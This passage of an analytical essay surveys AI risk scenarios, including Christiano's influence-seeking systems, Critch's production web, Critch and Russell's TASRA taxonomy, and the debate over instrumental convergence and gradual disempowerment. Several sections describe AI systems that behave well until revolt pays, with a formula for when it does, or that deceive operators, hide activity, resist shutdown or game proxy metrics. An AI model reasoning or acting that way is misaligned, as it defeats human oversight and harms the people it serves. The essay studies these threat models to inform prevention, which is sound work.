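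The pause worked before anyone had identified a culprit, and the authorities took years to find Sarao. It stopped every E-Mini trader at once, so nobody lost ground to a rival by waiting. It also caused almost no disruption, because a market can do without five seconds of trading.

### What people can measure

In March 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, a two-part account of how things might go wrong on a larger scale. He thought the usual picture of catastrophe, a malicious machine that surprises its makers, was probably mistaken.

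Christiano gives the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. A persuader can try different approaches and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder to learn this way, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to make people much better at the first kind of task than at the second. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and he expected the gap to widen between reported crime and actual crime, for example, or between feeling certain and knowing.

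A police force that has to halve the number of reported burglaries can prevent burglaries, which is difficult, or make them tedious to report. A human chief may reject the second method out of decency or fear of scandal. A system that tries thousands of methods and keeps whatever lowers the count will find it, along with some that no chief would have thought of. Christiano imagined the same thing happening elsewhere. Companies would profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Advisers would persuade investors who wanted to change the world that they had done so, without helping them do it.

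People would notice some of this and repair it by choosing better measures or banning particular abuses. Christiano thought these repairs would work for a while but eventually become too complicated for people to reason about. People would then automate the repairs too, using systems that again pursue something easy to measure. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people really would be getting richer, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

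This is the drift pathway, but it differs in one way from Hammer Co., where the Hammer Bots do exactly what their owner wants. Christiano was describing a world that has failed to solve intent alignment, where officials want safe streets but only know how to train systems that pursue low complaint counts. Even so, no person or machine in this half of the account sets out to take control from humanity, and the systems manipulate people because doing so improves the measures they are trained to pursue.

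Christiano's claim that the repairs must eventually fail is open to doubt. A burgled family knows it has been burgled, whatever the statistics say, and can vote accordingly. His claim therefore holds only if AI systems distort people's view of the world as well as the statistics, and do so faster than other systems can help people see through the distortion. He gave reasons to fear this but no measurements.

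### Systems that seek influence

The second half of Christiano's account concerns what training may produce by accident. Developers in effect search through a vast number of possible programs and keep the ones that score well. Some of those programs might seek influence, and they would score well too, because a program that scores badly doesn't get used and so gains no influence. Inspection may not reduce their share. If one program in ten seeks influence, and both kinds pass inspection 99% of the time, then one in ten of the approved programs still seeks influence. An inspection that rewards programs for seeming nice may even make things worse, because seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence.

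Christiano did not know how common influence-seeking systems would be. Many goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals would match what its developers intended. But training improves systems gradually, so a system might come to want roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending to. He found it very plausible that ordinary training would produce influence-seekers, and possible, though less likely, that it would do so almost every time, even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

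This half is close to the deliberate pathway, because the systems act strategically to gain power, though they do not need a common plan. At first they behave well, offering useful services and sensible advice, because this gains them influence while people can still switch them off. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. If people fix the small failures promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger.

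Good behaviour stops paying once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano gives no formula, but a simple one shows the connection between his two halves. Write *a* for the influence a system keeps by behaving, *b* for what it would have after a successful revolt, and *r* for the chance that people would regain control. If a failed revolt leaves it with nothing, revolt pays when

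(1 − *r*) × *b* > *a*.

If *b* is ten times *a*, the system does better to behave as long as people have more than a 90% chance of recovering. Its behaviour can change even if its goals stay the same. The drift in the first half lowers *r* without any AI system having to plan it, as police forces, ministries and armies automate their work and lose the staff who could do it by hand.

Christiano thought the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, creating conditions that other systems had not been trained for, and those would fail too. This would resemble the flash crash, except that influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards and people might be unable to get rid of them. He also described a bloodless version, in which generals issue an order and nothing happens.

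He conceded that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. He also saw no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and a system that never pursued the proxy at all. The two pathways differ in principle, but someone watching an automated police force suppress complaints might not be able to tell which one was happening.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) asked how an economy could come to run without people or any regard for them, a question Alexander had been unable to answer five years earlier. Critch answered with a story about a "production web", which he and Russell retold in 2023.

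The story starts with management software. Competing technology companies sell assistants that read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software run their staff. The story assumes that the software can do the whole job, including settling quarrels, and that managers will cooperate in automating themselves. In 2023 Critch and Russell made the second assumption easier to accept by having the software also handle the managers' publicity and networking. At this stage, a firm that regrets its purchase can easily go back to human managers.

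Then rivals have to follow, as Hammer Co. did, and nearly every firm automates or closes. This assumes that customers favor low prices and speed, and that no law prevents automation. Few people protest, because goods become cheaper, average living standards rise and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. A firm can no longer turn back on its own, but a rule that bound all firms would still work, though some output would be lost.

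The automated firms next begin to prefer trading with one another because they respond faster. A deal that takes ten exchanges of messages takes ten days with a partner that answers in a day, but ten minutes with one that answers in a minute. Competition, which earlier removed people from inside firms, now removes human-run firms from the chain of trade. This happens only where speed of dealing is worth more than anything a slower partner can offer, which will not be true everywhere, since concrete takes just as long to set however quickly the contract was agreed. Human-run banks also slow the automated firms down. In one version of the scenario, the firms switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without a paper trail, so this is also the last stage at which it would be easy to insist on records that people can read.

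After that, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight, together with factories that can build almost anything, supply everything the others need. Critch assumes that robots can do all the physical work, including repairing robots. Until they can, people keep the leverage that Butler's machine-minders had, because withholding one essential part or skill would stop the whole network.

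Alexander had been stuck at this point because every chain of ownership should end in a human shareholder. Critch's answer relies on human ignorance. Each company's objective is loosely to maximise production, but its real objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters, which its makers tuned to whatever proved productive in the software's early days. Board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. The scenario would fail here if owners could check and correct the software, an objection Christiano raised in a reply to Critch.

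Finally, the companies lose their commercial reason to protect people. A closed loop doesn't need people as workers or customers, so the protection that Alexander saw in ordinary markets is gone. In Critch's ending, the companies use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

This can happen only if governments fail to defend those resources. Critch argues that the courts would struggle, because American competition cases turn on whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers have more cheap goods than ever. But environmental law protects drinking water regardless of the price of consumer goods. Lawmakers would therefore have to overlook such laws, or give them up for fear of losing business to laxer countries, as they do in one of Critch's versions of the story.

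Intervention is easiest before the loop closes, while the companies still need something that people can withhold. Later it remains physically possible, but the same companies grow the food and run the power stations, so halting them would do terrible harm, unlike the exchange's pause in E-Mini trading. Critch and Russell think the best outcome of a late shutdown would be decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine, and the worst would be a war with the companies, or extinction before people could organise a defence. The characters in the story cannot easily see the turning point because it arrives while life is still improving.

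Critch wrote several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. He coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for events that tend towards one result regardless of who carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one member wanders off, the others carry on and that person catches up, and who leads hardly matters. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person. Likewise, correcting or closing one company would not stop the production web, because another would take over its role.

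Putting a human in the process may not prevent such harm either. In a companion story, two hostile countries build systems to detect an attack, and officers have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports one. After a malfunction, the officers start the same war that a fully automatic system would have started.

Critch chose the matching endings, so they show that he can imagine several routes to disaster but are little evidence of how likely any of them is. Critch and Russell also offer real precedents, such as the oil and tobacco industries, which people built and then found very hard to restrain. These industries are good evidence that a society can fail to control something harmful that it depends on. But they had rich human owners who lobbied to protect their profits, so they give little reason to think that an industry can end up serving nobody.

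Critch wanted developers to build AI systems with strong preferences against pushing humans aside. He also wanted societies to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he admitted nobody had worked out what that level was. In 2023 he and Russell used food regulation as a model. Small amounts of lead do damage that no diner could detect in one meal, so a public body tests the food for everyone. They suggested that companies might report how they use computing power, as they already report how they use money. They added that auditing individual companies would not be enough, and that some institution would eventually have to monitor how automated systems interact worldwide.

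Rules in one country might only change where the harmful systems operate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had noted the same difficulty in 2019, and took some hope from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries gave up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But giving up those chemicals cost countries much less than slowing their most productive industry would.

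## From 2023: Sorting AI risks by who intended them

### Three questions about a harm

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell tried to sort the dangers that AI poses to whole societies by who would be accountable for them. A treaty works best when governments know whose conduct it has to change. The countries that gave up ozone-destroying chemicals knew which factories made them, but there is no single company whose reform would stop a production web.

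Critch and Russell borrowed the fault tree from safety engineering. An engineer writes down the failure to avoid, divides its possible causes into cases, then divides those again. If every division covers all the possibilities, every possible cause ends up somewhere on the tree. But a complete tree can still be useless. Critch and Russell point out that you could divide disasters into those that happen on prime-numbered days of the month and those that don't, and learn nothing. They chose to divide by accountability because it helps show where new dangers might come from and what sort of policy might prevent them.

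Their tree sorts harms by whose actions led to them, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. If no single institution was primarily responsible for creating the harmful technology, the type is "diffusion of responsibility". If one institution was responsible, the type depends on its intentions. The harm is "bigger than expected" if the institution didn't expect a large effect on society, "worse than expected" if it wanted a large, good effect and got a bad one, and "willful indifference" if it accepted the harm as a side effect of something else it wanted, such as profit. The two remaining types cover people who want to do harm, and separate criminals who turn AI into a weapon from states that do so.

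### Ignorance, greed and nobody in particular

"Bigger than expected" describes a kind of ignorance. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, developers build a chatbot that helps people talk about stress. In six months of testing, the testers almost never regret using it, so the developers put a free version online. Soon more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. The bot often advises them to get some distance from the source of their stress. Someone who hears this alone may think about quitting her job and then drop the idea, but if her friends have all heard the same advice, quitting starts to look normal, and whole groups leave work or college together. The developers could not have seen this in their test because they never recruited a group of friends.

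Critch and Russell propose that AI systems act more cautiously as the number of copies grows. A bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park gives him a pleasant walk, but a million copies doing it at once would badly overcrowd the park. For this remedy to work, somebody has to know how many copies are running, which a single developer can arrange more easily than ten thousand separate hammer manufacturers can.

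The "worse than expected" category describes ignorance of what a system has learned. Critch and Russell imagine an email assistant that drafts replies and privately explains them to the user. When Julia invites you to a party, it suggests asking to come late and warns you not to mention your earlier plans with Kevin, because she might be jealous. The assistant learns from how often people send its drafts. People send more of them when they are nervous, so it learns to make them nervous, and after some years much of the population is afraid of giving offence. The company had measured use as a proxy for benefit, when it could have asked people how they felt about their email.

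A more technical remedy is to build a system that starts out uncertain about what its user wants and learns this from the user's behaviour. Such a system has less reason to deceive people, since deception would make its own information less reliable. Critch and Russell acknowledge that this does not address technology that changes what people want, as the email assistant does.

The deliberate pathway has no branch of its own on this tree. Critch and Russell classify risks by what the technology's makers intended, so a system that lied to its operators to avoid being switched off would count as "worse than expected", alongside the email assistant. Yet the two need different precautions, because one extra survey question might expose the email assistant, while a system planning against its makers could learn to produce good survey results.

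Diffusion of responsibility describes harm that develops gradually without any one person or group being to blame. In the illustrative story, scientists publish an algorithm that answers questions about people using data that is free or for sale. Employers use it to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year, and police use it to decide whom to investigate. People whose profiles suggest a high risk of arrest can't find work, some steal to get by, and police investigate the unemployed more closely.

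Some made-up figures show why this would be hard to notice. Suppose a man has a 2% chance of arrest in a year if he has a job and a 6% chance if he doesn't. The algorithm wrongly puts him at 6%, employers turn him away, and his chance of arrest rises to 6%. Anyone who checks the forecasts against later arrests will find the algorithm accurate. The scientists, the employers and the police can each defend their actions.

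Critch and Russell also use this type to cover any harms the other types leave out. It therefore includes harms as different as a stock market crash that was over within the hour and the end of the human economy. Knowing that a harm has no single author doesn't help much in judging how bad it is or whether anyone can undo it.

### How one case changes type

Critch and Russell's story about willful indifference is about a company, X-corp, that uses automated A/B testing. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the version that does better. X-corp's system runs these tests by itself and keeps the changes that bring in more users. It finds that the user base grows fastest when users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve.

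At first nobody at X-corp knows this. The case belongs under "worse than expected" because one company is responsible and it wanted a large effect but not the harm. The managers are acting out of ignorance, so better measurement might be enough to fix the problem.

Then some employees complain that X-corp has no adequate way to check whether its testing benefits users. The managers keep putting off changing the strategy because it makes so much money. The software and the damage are the same as before, but the case now counts as willful indifference. Better measurement alone will not help, because the managers have already been warned and prefer to ignore the warning.

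One employee gets an outside organisation to audit the company. The auditors cannot make sense of the testing system and find no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, and no law requires X-corp to make the system intelligible. Suppose that carrying on earns the company an extra *g*, that outsiders have a probability *p* of proving the harm, and that the penalty is then *F*. A company that cares only about money will stop if

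*p* × *F* > *g*.

If *g* is $50 million and *p* is one in ten, a penalty above $500 million is enough. If the system is so opaque that *p* is one in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed $50 billion. That would bankrupt most companies, and a court might well refuse to impose it. Systems that people can understand therefore make the law more effective as well as helping engineers. Critch and Russell want such systems partly because they give indifferent companies fewer chances to ignore harm.

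The change of type also gives managers a reason to avoid learning about harms. If the law punishes a company more severely once it knows about a harm, its executives may be safest never commissioning a study. Critch and Russell suggest that companies with many users should keep records of how they affect those users' well-being. Requiring these records would make it harder for companies to claim they didn't know about a harm.

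The case could move again. Suppose five rivals copy X-corp's method, and X-corp's managers finally want to drop it but would lose most of their users within a year if they did. Replacing the managers would then do little, and no single person or company would be causing the harm. A rule for X-corp alone would send its users to the rivals, so the remedy would have to cover all six companies.

### Sorting by speed and by what the AI does

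The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh classifies AI risks by how they unfold rather than by intention, separating decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and, in the usual version, begins when an extremely capable AI system escapes human control. An accumulative catastrophe grows out of smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption. A society could survive each of these alone, but together they weaken its ability to recover, until a shock it would once have withstood brings it down.

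This is close to drift, though drift need not end in a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki note that permanent disempowerment could happen without any acute disaster, and that people might stay alive and materially prosperous throughout. The residents of Hammer Co.'s town could lose their influence without ever experiencing a catastrophe.

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 distinguished two kinds of loss of control by what the AI system does. In active loss of control, the system undermines its overseers, for example by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop overseeing the system properly, and the system does nothing to cause this. The 2026 edition's questions about a system's surroundings, such as what its operators permit it to do, matter in both cases.

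These classifications do not correspond exactly. The flash crash was sudden, but most of the programs involved were not working against anyone's control. Christiano's influence-seeking systems are active, yet they might behave well for years.

### What researchers describe and what experts fear

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected descriptions of AI risks from existing classifications and coded each one by its cause, including whether it was intentional. In a version with 1,612 descriptions from 65 documents, they coded 34% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 31% as unclear about intent. The database had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents by the journal version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026).

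"Intentional" here covers any outcome that somebody expected while pursuing a goal, whether or not they wanted it. By this definition, Alexander's fish farmers pollute their lake intentionally, because each of them knows what his waste does. X-corp's managers would count too, once they expected the harm. So a third of the descriptions involve foresight, and a smaller share must involve malice.

The coding differs a good deal between subjects:

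| Subject of the description | Intentional | Unintentional | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that pursues its own goals against human ones | 50% | 13% | 36% |
| Competitive dynamics | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 16% | 39% | 45% |

In the first row, the intention nearly always belongs to the AI system. In the last row, which comes closest to drift, the largest group of descriptions gives no clear intention. The even split for competition makes sense because a company in a race may well expect to cut corners without expecting a disaster. But competitive dynamics make up only about 1% of the database, or at most 24 descriptions, so recoding one would shift the figures by at least four percentage points. All these shares measure what researchers have chosen to write about, not what is likely to happen.

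The same group used expert opinion to estimate likelihood. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts can read one another's anonymous reasons after each round and change their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the ones they knew about from 1 to 5 for severity over the next five years.

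Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance (uncertainty range 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. They gave misaligned AI roughly 17%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 7% for competition and 9% for misalignment.

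These numbers bear only indirectly on whether people could stop mattering. A catastrophe in this survey could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and $100 billion is about a tenth of what the flash crash briefly took off share prices. The definition of competitive dynamics covered races between AI developers or between states that might lead them to release unsafe systems, so Hammer Co. would not count. Five years is also a short time for drift, and the estimates are expert opinion with no track record behind them. The similar totals for competition and misalignment still suggest that this panel did not see competition as a minor risk compared with scheming machines.

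The experts put the chance of catastrophe from the concentration of power at 18%, falling only to 11% with precautions. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, suggests competition policy and labour protections for problems that safeguards on the models cannot address. But breaking up a dominant AI company would put more developers in the race as well as spreading power more widely, and the summary does not explain how to increase competition without increasing the pressure to cut corners.

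The panel also thought that users and the general public are the most exposed to AI risks but bear little of the responsibility for dealing with them. It assigned most of that responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. Saeri and colleagues call the result moral hazard, because a developer who slows down bears all the disadvantages of doing so, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

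### The pathways side by side

The table sets the drift pathway and the deliberate pathway beside misuse by people, which can look like either of them from a distance.

| | Drift pathway | Deliberate pathway | Human misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Many separate decisions to replace people, usually under competitive pressure | An AI system with goals of its own that acts to gain or keep power | A person, group or state that uses AI to do harm |
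| **Warning signs** | Institutions that can no longer work without AI; people with less and less to withhold | Deception, evasion of monitoring, resistance to shutdown | Attempts to obtain weapons, break into networks or run frauds with AI |
| **Speed** | Probably years or decades, with possible sudden crises | Possibly sudden, perhaps after years of good behaviour | From minutes for a cyberattack to years for a surveillance state |
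| **Reversibility** | Good at first, then worse as skills and alternatives disappear | Good while people can switch the system off, perhaps nil afterwards | Depends on the damage and on who holds power after it |
| **Who could stop it** | Governments, or a whole industry acting together; seldom one firm | The developer before release; later, whoever controls the computers it runs on | Developers who restrict access, police, other states |
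| **Remedy** | Rules that bind all competitors; monitoring of how automated systems interact | Alignment research, testing, limits on access and autonomy | Restricted access, law enforcement, treaties |

The entries on speed and reversibility are judgements about events that have not happened, and several could be wrong. Drift in particular can look more reversible than it is. Critch and Russell compare human dependence on AI to ants that feed on acacia trees, gradually lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees. An ant that could still digest other food would be free to leave. For people, the corresponding sign would be whether a hospital or a tax office can still do a day's work without its AI systems, which could be tested on an ordinary working day.

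Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to think about warning signs in general. They write *C*<sub>AI</sub> for what AI systems can do that matters, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for society's combined ability to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap between the two is

*G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>.

A growing gap does not prove danger. On an imaginary scale, AI capability might rise from 10 to 20 while control rises from 30 to 35. *G* then goes from −20 to −15, a shift in favour of AI, but control is still well ahead. A gap can also stay constant but already be unsafe. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that nobody has a scale for measuring either quantity, so the formula is mainly useful for showing what someone would need to establish to support a claim about losing control.

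Risks in one category can also lead to risks in another. A state might misuse AI to win a war, and its rivals might automate their armies in response, which would count as drift. Sienicki and Sienicki note that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from one route to disaster. But researchers must examine the alternative routes, and any weaknesses the routes share, before making claims about the overall risk. They also need separate evidence for each step on a route.

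### Would capable agents really seek power?

The deliberate pathway has a weak point that is easy to miss in the coffee machine example, because that machine has only one goal and nothing else it could lose by pursuing it. The usual argument extends the example to AI systems in general through "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, above all survival and power.

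The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this idea conflates three claims. The weakest is that power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Only the strongest supports a prediction of catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks people mostly defend the weakest.

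He uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might likewise find power useful but decide that gaining it would sacrifice too much else that it values.

Defenders of the argument reply that AI systems may be misaligned and so lack these scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to be more drastically misaligned. It could give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or have some other goal that can grow large enough to outweigh it.

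Suppose a medical system counts each cured patient as +1 and the disempowerment of humanity as −1,000,000. It will not seize control to cure half a million patients, but it will to cure two million, even though its designers may have considered a million a very large penalty. If it counted disempowerment as only −10, eleven cures would be enough. A designer could prevent this by capping the value of cures or ruling out some actions altogether, provided that training can reliably instil such limits.

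Thorstad doubts that modern systems would make errors of this size. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older language model, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. He adds that the best-known experiments in which agents learned the wrong goal used very simple systems. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys started to hoard the keys.

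The refusal is good evidence that the model could recognise a moral objection when someone described the plan to it. It is weaker evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody has pointed out the problem. During tests in 2026, for example, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. A break-in falls far short of an attempt to gain permanent control over humanity, so Thorstad's demand for evidence of the strongest claim still stands.

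The most careful reply to this line of criticism is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney assumes we know nothing about an agent's final goals and represents this ignorance by drawing the goals at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. The agent then chooses whatever serves its goals best on average. He concludes that the claim about power contains "an element of truth" but may often be of little use for prediction.

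A small example shows why both halves of that conclusion can hold. An agent is equally likely to prefer any of three possible futures, A, B and C. If one option lets it choose among all three and another leaves it only A and B, the first is never worse, and it is better in the third of cases where the agent likes C best. In this comparison, power is useful whatever the agent wants. But if the choice is between keeping A and B open and keeping B and C open, neither option gives it more power in any general sense, and you would have to know its goals to predict its choice.

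Most everyday choices probably resemble the second kind. An option that offers control over everything resembles the first, since it includes whatever the agent could have got in other ways. This fits Tarsney's finding that the argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The danger would then depend heavily on how much power an agent can get, which people decide when they hand over tasks and permissions.

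Tarsney says he is unsure how much weight to give the argument, partly because it remains unclear whether aligning AI systems will be hard. The random draw is also a way to represent our ignorance, and developers do not pick goals at random. They train systems on human writing and human approval, which should make some scruples much more likely than they would be by chance.

Thorstad may nevertheless ask for more than the danger requires, because his strongest claim concerns a wide range of agents, while the argument he criticises requires only that some of them seek power. If each of 100 independent systems had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. That figure overstates the risk if the systems are copies of a few models, since copies would tend to go wrong together or not at all. A single rogue system would also have to be unusually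 capable or well placed to win, because people could use the other 99 against it.

Even if Thorstad is right about agents in general, his reassurance depends on their having other aims that hold them back. An agent that turns down a profitable plan because it would hurt strangers costs its owner money, and a developer who is losing customers to a less scrupulous rival has a reason to train the refusal out. So competition could produce the kind of agent that the deliberate pathway requires, even though no developer set out to build one.

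## 2025: The gradual disempowerment argument

Thorstad and Tarsney disagree about whether capable machines would seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which six researchers released in January 2025, argues that people could permanently lose their power even if no machine ever sought any. The six include Jan Kulveit, who co-founded the ACS Research Group, and David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic. *Position*, the version that the machine-learning conference ICML published that July, states its conclusion in its subtitle, that humanity faces existential risk (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

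Earlier writers had mostly not explained why institutions serve people. Kulveit and colleagues offer an explanation, and most of their argument depends on it.

### Six claims

The argument consists of six claims. Some describe the world as it is, and others predict what AI would do to it.

| Claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, though nothing guarantees that they will. | Observation |
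| 2. They do so partly because people steer them and partly because they need human work and thought. | Observation, with an explanation that is hard to test |
| 3. As they come to need people less, both influences weaken, and the systems drift away from what people want. | Prediction |
| 4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that hurt people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively. | Prediction, based on an observation about present incentives |
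| 5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse. | Observation about today, prediction about AI |
| 6. If they drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to stay alive. | Prediction |

Christiano's police force, which could halve reported burglaries by making reporting tedious, is an example of the fourth claim. The second and sixth claims need the most examination, because the second explains why people have any influence to lose and the sixth is where the argument reaches catastrophe.

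### Steering institutions and being needed by them

Kulveit and colleagues call people's influence over institutions explicit when they exert it on purpose, by voting, choosing what to buy or protesting. Influence is implicit when it comes from institutions' need for human work. Hammer Co., for example, has an interest in its town having a decent road and a clinic, even if nobody votes or protests for them, because it needs workers who are healthy and can get to work.

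Automation removes the implicit influence directly, because Hammer Bots don't need a clinic. It also weakens explicit steering, much of which depends on people's wages and work. The former staff can't strike, and a boycott would have no effect because they couldn't afford the hammers anyway. They can still vote, but a vote has no effect unless officials carry out the result, and a government can automate its officials too.

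It is hard to know how much of people's good treatment comes from each kind of influence, because no modern society has been able to do without human work. Duvenaud gives the implicit kind great weight. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told the interviewer Wiblin in August 2025.

Slavery is an obvious counterexample, since plantation owners needed enslaved workers for almost everything and treated them appallingly. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on the same danger, cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies became rigid hierarchies. Their rulers needed peasants as much as any modern employer needs staff. Industrial states, by contrast, needed educated people who could move about, trade and invent things. Duvenaud argues that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power ended up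 with better armies and more productive economies.

The protection therefore seems to depend on the kind of work. An overseer can force somebody to cut cane much more easily than to invent a better engine. This makes the second claim more modest, and it means the protection could weaken well before the last job disappears. If machines took over educated work first and left people with tasks that a camera could supervise, institutions would still need human labour but would have less reason to keep the labourers free.

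### The economy

People steer the economy mainly with money, and most of them get it by working. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of the gross domestic product of the United States, the value of everything the country produces in a year. Workers receive about 60% of national income as pay, which is called the labour share. The two figures overlap because households pay for their spending with wages, as well as with dividends, pensions and benefits.

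If automation cut the workers' $60 to $10, households could keep spending $70 only if they received another $50 some other way, such as through dividends or government payments. A nurse who lives on her wages would then need to own shares or live under a government that chose to support her. If the money did not reach her, companies would produce for whoever had it, including other companies and the state, and her wishes would stop affecting what they made. Estimating how far wages would actually fall requires economic models.

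Kulveit and colleagues expect four incentives to push companies towards AI. One is competitive pressure, which emptied Hammer Co. Another is that AI systems are easier to multiply than people. Training another surgeon takes a decade or more, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system onto as many computers as it can afford and run it day and night. They also expect gaps in governance, because AI develops faster than legislatures and regulators can respond. A company that replaces its staff within a year may finish before anyone has worked out which rules apply.

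The remaining incentive, which "Gradual Disempowerment" calls anticipatory disinvestment, can operate before AI can do the work well. Suppose a degree costs a student $100,000 in fees and lost pay, and raises her earnings by $20,000 a year. Over a forty-year career, it brings in an extra $800,000. If she expects AI to take the job after three years, it brings in only $60,000, and she is better off not enrolling. If enough students think the same way, employers will later find too few graduates and buy AI systems they would otherwise have turned down, so the expectation can help make itself true even if it was wrong at the start.

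Employers can cause the same shortage themselves. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does any task 20% faster and 10% better than a junior office worker, for $10,000 a year. A firm that is fond of its staff can keep them all and hire fewer beginners. But managers start as beginners, so after some years the firm has fewer people who know the business well enough to run it or to check what the software is doing. By then better systems can do mid-level employees' work too, and a recession gives the firm an occasion to let them go. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement". They apply it mainly to large office-based companies, and they accept that unions, regulation and sceptical managers could slow it.

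### Culture

Until recently, ideas could spread only through people, so an idea that ruined or killed its followers tended to disappear along with them. Tom Davidson calls this part of the argument a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly sceptical response. Cultures have had to keep people alive and economically productive, and they will no longer have to once AI makes human labour obsolete.

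AI systems can write, summarise, rank and answer one another's texts, so they can hold and spread ideas, as people do. Suppose each person who holds a harmful belief passes it to an average of 0.8 other people before giving it up. A hundred believers pass it to 80 people, who pass it to 64, and the belief eventually dies out. But if each AI system that adopts the belief passes it to an average of 1.1 other systems, a hundred systems lead to about 260 after ten rounds, even if no person ever adopts it.

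Duvenaud expects culture to pass more and more from machine to machine. This might be harmless while it stays among machines, but it starts to matter when the same systems choose people's news, advise their ministers or keep them company. He thinks competition would favour ideas that promote growth for its own sake, and that human tastes, such as a love of art or pleasure in hearing children laugh, would lose out.

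This is the hardest part of the argument to check. People have always taken up ideas that ruined them, from crusades to investment bubbles, so they were never very good at rejecting harmful ones. There is also no agreed measure of how well a culture serves its members, which makes it hard to tell whether things are getting worse. People keep some influence over culture as long as somebody wants their attention, since a programme that no one watches earns nothing from advertisers. But attention is only a proxy for what is good for viewers, and a system that can make a different film for each of them will probably become better at holding it than any studio, whether or not they are glad afterwards.

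### The state

A government needs people to pay taxes on their wages, serve as soldiers and police, and do the paperwork, and all of them can refuse. A president who wants troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that some of the soldiers may have relatives in it. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the fighting and the paperwork, no person would be in a position to refuse, and the machines would refuse only if somebody had built them to.

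Duvenaud thinks governments would then start to see civil liberties as a burden. Governments tolerate protests partly because most people have to be at work in the morning. If 30 or 40% of the population had no job and plenty of time to block roads, he expects that the state would either restrict protest or collapse. It would also lose a reason to let people move around freely, since nobody would need to get to work. Wiblin pointed out the tension that people seem to lose their political power because they have too much of it, and Duvenaud agreed. Duvenaud thinks it would make little difference which party governed, because any party would face the same pressure from countries that automated faster.

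All this assumes that governments treat people well mainly because doing so benefits the state. Drago and Laine give three reasons states have come to care more about their people over the past few centuries. Enlightenment thinkers changed people's ideas about the individual, growing wealth made help affordable, and states gained an interest in having free, educated and prosperous citizens. AI would undermine the third reason. It would make help even more affordable, and it could shift ideas about the individual in either direction.

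Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners even though the state doesn't need their work. But pensioners vote, many have working children, and today's workers expect to draw pensions one day. The treatment of pensioners is therefore weak evidence of how a state would treat its people if hardly anyone worked.

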